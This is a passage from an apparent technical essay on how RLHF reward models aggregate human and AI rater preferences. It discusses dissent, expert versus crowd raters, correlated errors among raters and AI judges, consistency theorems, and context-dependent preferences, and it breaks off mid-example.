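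Using every label made the model less confident on all pairs, but did not enable it to identify divisive ones. Both versions favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. In a second type of model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, the gap between responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. Keeping dissenting labels is therefore not enough for a reward model's output to show when raters would disagree about new responses. Zhang and colleagues separated divisive pairs from agreed ones more accurately by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response.

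Instructions and tools may matter as much as the rule for combining labels. Liu and colleagues asked the same people to label three similar sets of comparisons. When the raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding guidelines for each comparison raised it to 72.1, and a full protocol that included search engines and AI assistants raised it to 74.2.

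NVIDIA's results are often cited in favour of strict filtering, but they do not isolate the effect of dropping dissenting labels. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on four datasets and tested it on RewardBench, where it scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with the volunteer-made Open Assistant, 73.9% with Anthropic's 2022 data and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger models, better guidelines and more labels per item. In addition, benchmarks like RewardBench treat one choice per pair as correct, which favours methods that remove disagreement.

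### From generalists to specialists

HelpSteer moved towards specialist raters over its three generations. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues removed prompts containing code because their raters had no expertise in it. In HelpSteer3-Preference, specialists labelled 54% of the comparisons. Science raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed work experience as software engineers, and the others had to be fluent in the language they judged. Multimodal RewardBench used experts in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects, hired at $250 an hour.

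Evidence about the leading companies is thinner but suggests the same trend. *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 1,000 software engineers gave feedback on Anthropic's coding tool through the contractor Snorkel AI. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025. This evidence does not show what share of the companies' preference data comes from specialists, or whether a specialist's label counts for more than anyone else's.

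The choice between experts and crowdworkers changes the labels. *Whose Gold?* compared the two pools on the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts agreed with each other. The pools gave different labels, counting ties, in 23.6% of these cases and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. This probably understates the difference, because comparisons on which each pool is unanimous tend to be easier. Across the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analysis broke ties within a pool.

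The two experts on each item gave different labels 50.1% of the time. If a developer placed experts in a higher tier, the experts would have no agreed answer for about half the comparisons, so the developer would still need weights within that tier.

*Whose Gold?* conjectures that the choice of rater pool would affect reward models, but did not train any on the two sets of labels. It did test three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One untested explanation is that these models learned from crowdworkers' preference data. If so, a developer who hires experts but uses an AI judge for the remaining labels may unintentionally reintroduce the crowd's preferences.

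## Raters whose judgements are not independent

The theorem applies even to raters who copied one another, because it starts from each rater's rewards and sets no condition on how the rater arrived at them. When Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi describe each weight as "independent of the group", they mean that it stays the same whoever else is present. This conclusion conflicts with the usual statistical remedy for raters who tend to make the same mistakes. Two such raters each add less information when the other is present, so the remedy is to lower their weights only when both are present.

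### Counting a copied opinion once

Take four new raters, two of whom hold the same opinion:

| Rater | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| z | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| v | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A developer who discovers that y copied x's answers might count their shared opinion only once. Each of the three opinions then gets a third of the weight, and the group values *a* at (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63.

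The group can be split into two pairs, x with z and y with v. Neither pair contains a duplicate, so the developer weights both members of each pair equally. The first pair values *a* at 0.5 and the second values it at 0.55. Both pairs prefer a 60% chance of the tactful reply over *a*, but the four together prefer *a*, which violates even weak consistency. The opinion that x and y share has half the weight in each pair, so it has half the weight in any weighted average of the pairs' outputs. A rule that gives it a third of the weight in the full group therefore cannot meet the weighted averaging requirement.

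The developer could permanently halve the weights of x and y. Each opinion would then get a third of the weight in the full group, but x would count for only half as much as z even when y is absent and there is nothing to correct.

Another option is to aggregate opinions instead of people. Then x and y count as one member, so the two pairs overlap and the requirement, which covers only groups with no member in common, does not apply. This works only for exact copies. If y valued *a* at 0.201, y would count as a separate member, and the weight of the nearly shared opinion would jump from a third to a half. The method would also count a thousand people as one if they had reached the same opinion independently.

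### The best weights for correlated raters

Suppose the raters are instruments, each reporting a response's true value plus an error that averages zero. The covariance matrix Σ describes how large the errors are and how they vary together. If the weights w add up to 1, the weighted average has error variance wᵀΣw. This is smallest when all entries of Σw are equal, so the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones.

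Let the errors of x, y and z each have variance 1. The errors of x and y have a correlation of 0.5, and z's error is unrelated to either. The condition on Σw becomes

w(x) + 0.5w(y) = 0.5w(x) + w(y) = w(z),

so the weights are in the ratio 2:2:3. If y leaves, x and z should count equally. The arrival of y therefore lowers x's weight from the same as z's to two-thirds of it, although the theorem requires that ratio to stay fixed.

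In this case, ignoring the correlation and weighting raters equally gives an error variance of 4/9 ≈ 0.444, less than 4% above the minimum of 3/7 ≈ 0.429. If every pair of raters had the same correlation and all raters had equally large errors, equal weights would be best for every group, and the theorem and the statistics would be compatible. They conflict when some pairs of raters are more correlated than others.

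The conflict is sharper when raters also differ in accuracy. Suppose x's error has variance 1, y's has variance 4, and their correlation is 0.8. The best weights are then 4/3 for x and −1/3 for y. If x rates *a* above *b* by 0.1 and y rates it above *b* by 0.6, the best estimate of the difference is (4 × 0.1 − 0.6)/3 ≈ −0.07, which puts *b* above *a*. The two raters' errors tend to rise and fall together, but y's are larger, so a high report from y suggests that x's report is also too high. This inference is sound if the reports are treated as noisy measurements, but it overrules a unanimous preference, which no consistent rule can do.

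Even when correlation doesn't change the weights, it makes the raters' average less precise. If n raters' errors have variance 1 and a common correlation ρ, their average has variance (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 10/3.7 ≈ 2.7 independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

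### When evidence should add up

Independent raters cause a different problem for averaging. Suppose *a* was initially as likely to be factually correct as not, and two raters with separate evidence each judge that it is correct with probability 0.7. Each judgement multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, or a probability of 0.84, but any average of the two judgements is still 0.7. Either rater alone would prefer a 75% chance of a prize to a prize that depends on *a* being correct. Someone with both raters' evidence would rightly prefer the prize that depends on *a*.

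If both raters had relied only on the same article, the second judgement would add nothing, and 0.7 would be the correct answer. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper in management science, examines cases where experts share some but not all of their information. Suppose the article alone supports a probability of 0.6, or odds of 3/2. Each rater's own evidence then contributes the remaining factor of 14/9. Counting the article once gives odds of 3/2 × (14/9)² ≈ 3.6, or a probability of 0.78. The correct probability for the same two reports can therefore be 0.70, 0.78 or 0.84, depending on how much evidence the raters share.

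This is compatible with Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's result that averaging agrees with Bayesian updating, because their signals are events that exclude one another, and a set of signals means that one of them occurred. For example, if a developer knows that a label came from one of two teams, one right 70% of the time and the other 90%, the chance that it is right lies between those figures. Two raters' votes do not exclude one another, because the developer observes both.

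Pooled reward models also average raters' judgements. If each rater chooses *a* with probability 0.7, the reward gap is about 0.85, whether there are two raters or two hundred. Adding the log-odds of two independent judgements would give 1.69. Both gaps rank *a* higher, but the larger one would push the language model harder towards *a*.

### Agreement for different reasons

Unanimity can mislead even when nobody copied anyone. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) describes two central bank committee members who must judge whether raising interest rates would do only limited harm. Laura specialises in labour markets and Ray in real estate.

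| Probability of only limited harm to | Laura's estimate | Ray's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| the labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| the property sector | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| both | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both specialists put the probability of "both" at 0.09, so any weighted average of their beliefs does too. But they reach that number for opposite reasons, since each is pessimistic about the sector the other knows better. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. If the committee trusted each specialist on their own sector and treated the sectors as independent, the probability would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

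Hill's alternative takes account of people's confidence in each of their beliefs. To reach a consensus, each person sets aside the beliefs they hold with least confidence until the remaining ones no longer contradict anyone else's. In one version, the group adopts the probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from its members' probabilities, with a separate weight for each person on each question. Suppose Laura has three-quarters of the weight on the labour market, Ray has three-quarters on real estate, and neither has much confidence in the figure for "both". The group then gives each sector a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Two events that each have a probability of 0.7 must occur together with a probability of at least 0.4, so the figure for "both" rises to 0.4, the closest possible value to the 0.09 that Laura and Ray each reported.

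The same thing can happen with raters. Suppose a reply about a diagnosis is useful only if it is both accurate and kind. A doctor is confident that it is accurate but doubts that it is kind, and a counsellor thinks the reverse. Their probabilities are the same as Laura's and Ray's. Both prefer a rival reply that they think has a 20% chance of being useful, so a consistent rule must prefer the rival too. A developer who asked the doctor only about accuracy and the counsellor only about kindness would choose the first reply.

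This gives each rater a different weight on different questions. In the earlier example with warmth and detail, such weights accidentally reversed a shared preference because of who had compared what. Here the developer intends the reversal. But question-by-question weights don't correct for duplicate raters. A second rater with Laura's beliefs and confidence would double the weight of her opinion.

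### What is known about human raters

To measure correlated errors, a researcher needs to know the correct answers, which few preference datasets contain. Agreement between raters can't replace those answers, because it can come from either accuracy or shared errors. Two raters who each pick the better response 80% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, agree on 84% of comparisons. Two independent raters who are each right 91% of the time also agree on 84%, so a researcher who sees only the labels can't distinguish the two pairs.

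The evidence that human raters share errors is mostly indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Adding more raters would largely cancel out random errors, but not a bias that the raters share.

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, argued that crowdworkers' labels are correlated and that standard methods for combining them, such as Dawid and Skene's, do not model this well enough. Their method, which allows for correlation, had the highest average accuracy of those they compared on 17 real datasets. Those datasets had correct answers, so the result supports correcting for dependence when raters are used as instruments for finding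 such answers.

Raters may make similar errors because they were trained or selected in the same way. *Max-MIG* (2019), which proposes a method for learning from crowds, models junior raters whose mistakes are highly correlated because the same senior expert advised them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a project that relied on a "super group" of raters who had agreed closely with experts. Raters chosen this way may share the experts' blind spots as well as their skill.

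The raters from NVIDIA's two contractors had different scoring habits, which suggests that employers may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that working conditions can shift the judgements of many raters at once. For instance, the members of a team hurrying to meet a deadline may all start to favour short responses. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and offers a framework for auditing it.

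Shared guidelines have a less certain effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 American crowdworkers the written coding rules from published papers and had each worker label up to 20 texts. They disagreed more on ambiguous texts, and they matched other human coders less well than language models did. Shared instructions evidently leave plenty of room for individual judgement. But when guidelines raise agreement, they may spread a mistaken interpretation as easily as a correct one.

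### Raters who consult an AI system

The clearest experimental evidence of dependence among human raters concerns AI assistance. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people for each excerpt. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked unaided. The main comparison covered 200 excerpts and used GPT-4's suggestions:

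| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |

Full consensus was most common, at 38%, when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. The suggestions made raters more confident but not faster. They also changed which labels raters chose. Majorities of unaided raters found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while majorities of raters who saw text suggestions found it in 19.

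A developer who judged quality by agreement would conclude that the suggestions had helped. GPT-4 would also appear to improve, because its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.47 against an answer key from unaided raters and 0.79 against one from raters who had seen its suggestions. The size of the effect on preference data could differ, because choosing themes is a different task from comparing responses, and specialists might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do.

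This can happen even when raters are not shown suggestions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI as a "single, authoritative, always-available source that many individuals consult privately". The judgements of raters who never meet can therefore be dependent if they consult the same chatbot, and nothing in their labels identifies the cause. Some developers deliberately give raters such tools. Liu and colleagues did, and their reward model's benchmark score improved, but that does not show whether the raters' remaining errors became more alike.

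### AI judges

Many developers now use language models in place of some human raters to compare responses. Researchers have measured dependence among these AI judges much more directly than among human raters, because they can run every AI judge on the same items with known answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each) on 1,133 comparisons from RewardBench. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), tested on 400 comparisons, had an error correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.4 independent judges. They were far more accurate than the ten, at about 92% compared with 63%, but their few mistakes were largely the same, and all three erred together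 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or an architecture, but also when both were accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it found only a small difference in correlation between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, and the most closely correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes on that test and 2.0 on RewardBench. When all nine agreed on an item in the first test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong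 answer.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark.

Ignoring this dependence can make weak results look strong. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons from one RewardBench category and tested whether the ten judges significantly favoured the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each comparison as one observation. In two other categories, the choice of test made almost no difference.

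Correlations between raters can be hard to correct for even when they are known. Kohli tried weights based on the inverse correlation matrix, much like the 2:2:3 weights above. On RewardBench, these weights recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to dependence, but on another dataset they did worse than a plain majority vote. Hossain and colleagues built a filter that ranks comparisons by how independent the agreeing judges are. Four judges who agree score 2 if their errors are unrelated but only 4/√10 ≈ 1.26 if every correlation is 0.5, which is less than the 1.73 that three independent judges would score. Hossain and colleagues' selection procedure, which could pick this filter, another filter or majority voting, picked majority voting on all eight outside datasets.

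The effective number of judges is also an incomplete guide to a panel's quality. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies, whose effective number was only 1.4.

How much a panel of AI judges is worth also depends on what it is used for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared 32 models with 100 human labels per item on three language-inference tasks. The panel was worth about two votes at identifying the most common human answer. It did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people at reproducing the distribution of human answers. Adding more judges with similar errors would raise those figures to at most about 4. So a large panel of AI judges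 is a poor substitute for a varied population, even if each judge predicts the typical answer well.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern with ratings from 36 people. A GPT-5 judge tracked the group's average better than 29 of them did individually. Averaging ratings from more people improved the match substantially, but adding more AI judges helped only a little. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites a more favourable result from forecasting, an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. However, that study used only 31 questions, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

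### When to correct for dependence

The argument for correcting for dependence between raters assumes that raters are measuring instruments. A mistake isn't made correct by many raters sharing it, so a developer who wants the truth should discount repeated evidence, even if that means giving up consistency. AI judges also count as instruments, since developers use them to estimate what people would say.

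If raters are voters, their similarity is no reason to discount them. Two sisters may both like short replies because they grew up in the same house, but each still has to read the replies. Giving them a single shared vote would penalise close communities for agreeing. On this reading, the theorem is right to count x and y as two votes, provided that y's answers express y's own preference.

That condition fails when raters copy a chatbot's suggestions. Giving those raters less weight would not reveal what they actually want, so the developer has to collect their opinions before they see any suggestion. Sampling is a separate problem when raters stand in for a wider public, since a hundred people from one town represent a country poorly. The developer can address this by recruiting more widely or by giving each region a fixed weight.

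A developer with instruments can often get most of the benefit of correction and stay consistent by calculating weights once for the whole pool and keeping them when raters leave. With weights of 2:2:3, if y leaves, x and z stay at 2:3 instead of moving to 1:1, which raises the error variance from 0.50 to 0.52. The increase can be much larger when there are many duplicates. If ten exact copies share the weight of one independent rater and nine of them leave, the last copy has a tenth of the other rater's weight, and the variance is 0.83.

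Estimating a correlation for every pair of raters is usually impossible. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 raters and at most five labels on each of its 40,476 comparisons, so at least 98% of the possible pairs of raters never judged the same item. Correlations within a contractor's workforce are easier to estimate. Suppose one contractor supplies 100 raters and another supplies 10, with a correlation of 0.3 within each workforce and none between them. The larger workforce then provides as much information as 3.3 independent raters, and the smaller one as much as 2.7. The two contractors' averages should therefore have nearly equal weight if the raters are treated as instruments measuring the same thing, but the larger workforce should have ten times the weight if they are treated as voters expressing their own preferences.

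## Preferences that change with the context

In Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's theorem, each rater has one reward function, which stays the same however the developer collects the comparisons, but real raters are less consistent. A rater may prefer the short reply to the wedding question when the user is a colleague of the couple, and the long one when the user is the bride's sister. The same rater may choose differently if the replies swap places, or judge by tact in one batch and by accuracy in the next because the instructions changed.

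A fixed reward function can represent preferences that depend on the user's situation, provided that the developer records the situation and the function takes it as an input. If preferences also depend on how the developer asks the question, a fixed reward function can't fit them, because the rater gives conflicting answers about the same replies in the same situation. If the criterion for judging replies changes and the dataset doesn't record which one was used, each answer may be sound by its own criterion, but pooling the answers mixes the criteria in proportions that nobody chose.

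### Decoys and cycles

Marketing researchers Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) documented such shifts in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. Their design starts with two comparable products that differ in attributes such as price and quality, then adds a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them but not worse than the other. The decoy makes people more likely to choose the product that beats it, a result known as the attraction effect. Fixed rewards rule this out, because a new option can take choices away from the other two but cannot add any. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) later applied the same design to language models.

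*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that the effect can arise in a person whose views on each attribute never change. Suppose a rater ranks replies separately for warmth and for detail, then combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which a reply gets one point for each reply ranked below it. Points for warmth have a weight of 0.55 and points for detail have a weight of 0.45. Reply *a* is warmer and reply *b* is more detailed, so *a* wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Now add reply *c*, which is colder than both and falls between them in detail. The warmth ranking is *a*, *b*, *c* and the detail ranking is *b*, *c*, *a*. Reply *a* now scores 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 and *b* scores 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45, so the rater switches to *b*.

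InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, so a weak response could have affected how they ordered two better ones, though the effect was probably small. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 people chose the option that a weaker one (the decoy) was meant to favour 52% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Only seven people differed significantly from chance, and two of those seven chose it less often. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* found that a decoy could lead people to choose a gamble worth three points less, but not, on average, when the difference was larger. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no effect with gambles that had three outcomes, and cites three studies that found none when people saw options without numbers. Chatbot responses are also prose rather than numbers, and it is harder to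 tell that one paragraph is worse than another in every respect than to compare two prices.

One person's choices can also form a cycle. Amos Tversky showed this in 1969 with a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly and the odds of winning rose slightly from one gamble to the next. Some people took the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first and last. *Decision Forest* (2019) uses this as an example of choices that no ranking can explain. A rater could do the same by preferring the warmer of two replies unless the other is at least 10 points more accurate. If three replies score 80, 75 and 70 for accuracy, and each is warmer than the one before, this rater prefers the 75 to the 80, the 70 to the 75, and the 80 to the 70. Majorities can form such cycles even when every voter is consistent, but here the cycle is within one rater's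 preferences, so that rater has no reward function for a developer to include in an average.

### Asking the same rater again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how stable people's preferences between chatbot responses are. Ten people judged pairs of responses to queries from their own chat histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

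This doesn't prove that their rewards had changed. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed reward gap of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 picks the better response 80% of the time. Two independent picks then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. (The real figure mixes easy and hard pairs, and counts a switch to "about the same" as a mismatch.)

Random slips are also fairly harmless. Suppose a rater reports the wrong choice with probability e on every pair. A response that would otherwise win a share p of its comparisons now wins

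p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If e is below one half, this rises with p. So when every pair gets equally many comparisons, ranking responses by wins gives the same order as before, though with smaller gaps.

But the figures for slight and strong preferences suggest that slips are more common on close pairs, where they may also matter most. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. When the reversals were random, the average reward gap halved at about 16% wrong labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Unsure raters would do less damage than reversing all the closest pairs, since they would get only some of them wrong.

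Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicts that are harder to attribute to slips. In the PRISM dataset, they compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of the scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a rater with no opinion, as is likely for the greeting, from one who forms an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Only the latter's answers contain any information about values, and a noise parameter alone doesn't separate the two cases.

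Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. All 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity were within one point of the original, and 16 were identical. But similarity may be easier to judge than preference. Averages over many people can also be stable even when individual judgements are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) repeatedly split human preferences about advertisements in chatbot responses into random halves and found a split-half reliability of at least 0.966. This test cannot detect influences that affect both halves equally, such as the wording of the question.

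### Order, wording and format

Order effects are easiest to isolate in AI judges, because a researcher can first repeat identical requests to measure how much a judge's answers vary. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests. It changed its verdict on 8.5% to 8.8% of pairs when the two options swapped places. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that an AI judge agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the response people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second.

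A developer can deal with order effects by showing each pair in both orders equally often. More generally, suppose a rater has reward function u_c under presentation c, and a share s_c of the comparisons use that presentation. The average Σ s_c u_c is a single reward function, so the theorem applies to it. But the average depends on the shares, so the developer must keep them fixed when new raters join. Averaging also requires the rater to have a reward function under each presentation, and a rater with cyclic preferences doesn't have one.

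Rewording instructions seems to matter less for people than the reactor example suggests. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten people rated 650 items under differently worded instructions, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.80. The paper cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72. Changing what a question directs attention to can have a larger effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) asked people to compare ways of acting in simple decision problems. Changing the question moved their answers towards whichever of three models of choice the researchers had targeted. The paper recommends this to make people's answers fit the model that the training algorithm assumes, but it also means the developer influences which preferences the data contain.

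Raters may not notice when someone misreports their choice. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain why. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. Some explanations still matched the original choice, so a failure to object doesn't show that the preference had disappeared. But the missed swaps do make written explanations poor evidence of why a rater chose a response.

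Scores and direct comparisons can also disagree. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response separately out of 100 and by comparing the two directly. The scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, but the direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference answer favoured one response, direct comparison produced a winner 97.9% of the time and had an accuracy of 78.5%. Most of the extra decisions therefore reflected real differences that the scores did not show.

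In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 and direct human comparisons for the same 500 pairs of responses. The two formats gave the same result, either the same winner or a tie, for only 40.6% of pairs. In most of the other cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where neither resulted in a tie. Since they collected the scores and comparisons independently, some of this disagreement may reflect differences between raters rather than inconsistency in any one rater's preferences.

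The feedback format also affected how good the finished system appeared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the results by direct comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the score-trained model by 5.

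An advantage of comparisons is that raters don't need to use a scale in the same way. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied expert judgements of aesthetics. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs.

### A criterion missing from the data

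In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the criterion in the instructions. They prove that, under a mild extra condition, comparisons still reveal the ranking of responses by average utility if the random effects of hidden context on different responses are independent and have the same distribution. But no method that uses only comparisons can recover that ranking in every case.

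They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and measured how often each model scored a harmful response higher than a safe response to the same prompt.

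| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a different kind of reward model, which gives each response a mean and a variance instead of one number. The statistic r² is the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. A low r² indicates that something outside the text affected the judgements. When the researchers combined the two halves, r² fell to 0.53, although nothing in the data indicated that there were two criteria.

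The spread can also serve as a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. In one version of the model, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness. In another, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3% and accuracy fell by two points. Like the worst-off rule, this is a cautious rule rather than a weighted average. If the developer knows which criterion each rater used, a simpler solution is to train two reward models, one for each criterion, and choose the weights openly instead of letting the number of comparisons of each kind determine how much harmlessness counts.

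Later work supports predicting a spread, since models that predict a distribution of rewards were better at identifying divisive pairs, as the section on annotation pipelines described. But we can't tell from a wide spread whether raters have different values or understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues add that repeating questions won't help with this, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time.

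### Reward models that take the context as input

A more direct approach is to give the reward model the missing information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this for a user's personal circumstances. Participants compared a response written with access to facts about them to one written without it. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalized response 38.7% of the time and the unpersonalized one 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal facts wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

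The researchers then trained a reward model that takes the query, the response and the user's stored facts as inputs. It scores twelve features, three of which concern the use of those facts, and learns a weight for each. For people who were not in its training data, it predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. The AI judge and the existing models also received the stored facts, so the improvement can't come from the extra information alone. Training on judgements by the users concerned probably accounts for much of it.

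When the context is clear enough, raters can agree on whether a preference applies. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a stated preference should affect an answer, two people judged this for 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25% of them, after the researchers had revised 112 of the situations.

In the theorem's terms, this kind of reward model has a longer prompt. A rater who wants one reply for the colleague and another for the sister has a single reward function u(*x*, *y*), where *x* includes who is asking. The remaining question is whether the rater must have the same weight for every *x*.

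### Doctors on medicine, programmers on code

Suppose first that the options are the possible responses to one prompt. Consistency then requires only that if two groups both prefer one lottery over responses to that prompt, so does their union. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, provided that the raters' rewards for that prompt are varied enough and that all raters rank one pair of responses the same way. The group's reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

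r_A(*x*, *y*) = Σ w_x(i) u_i(*x*, *y*) / Σ w_x(i),

where the sums run over the highest tier present for that prompt. Nothing connects the weights w_x for one prompt to those for another. A developer can put doctors in the top tier for medical prompts and programmers in the top tier for code, or give each group a larger weight on its own subject.

Now suppose that the options are whole policies, where a policy specifies how the language model responds to every prompt. If μ(*x*) is the share of prompts that are *x*, and π(*x*) is the policy's response, rater i values the policy at

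U_i(π) = Σ μ(*x*) u_i(*x*, π(*x*)).

If all raters agree about one pair of policies and their values are varied enough, strict consistency gives each rater one weight v(i), so that U_A = Σ v(i) U_i / Σ v(i). Substituting the formula for U_i and collecting the terms for each prompt gives

U_A(π) = Σ μ(*x*) [Σ v(i) u_i(*x*, π(*x*)) / Σ v(i)].

The bracket is the group's reward for the response to *x*, with the same weights v(i) for every prompt. Under weak consistency and strong richness, each rater's tier is also the same for every prompt.

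An example shows what goes wrong if the weights vary. A doctor and a programmer compare two policies, P and Q, on one medical prompt and one coding prompt, which are equally common. The table shows how much each rater would gain if the developer replaced Q with P. The group gives the doctor three-quarters of the weight on medicine and the programmer three-quarters on code.

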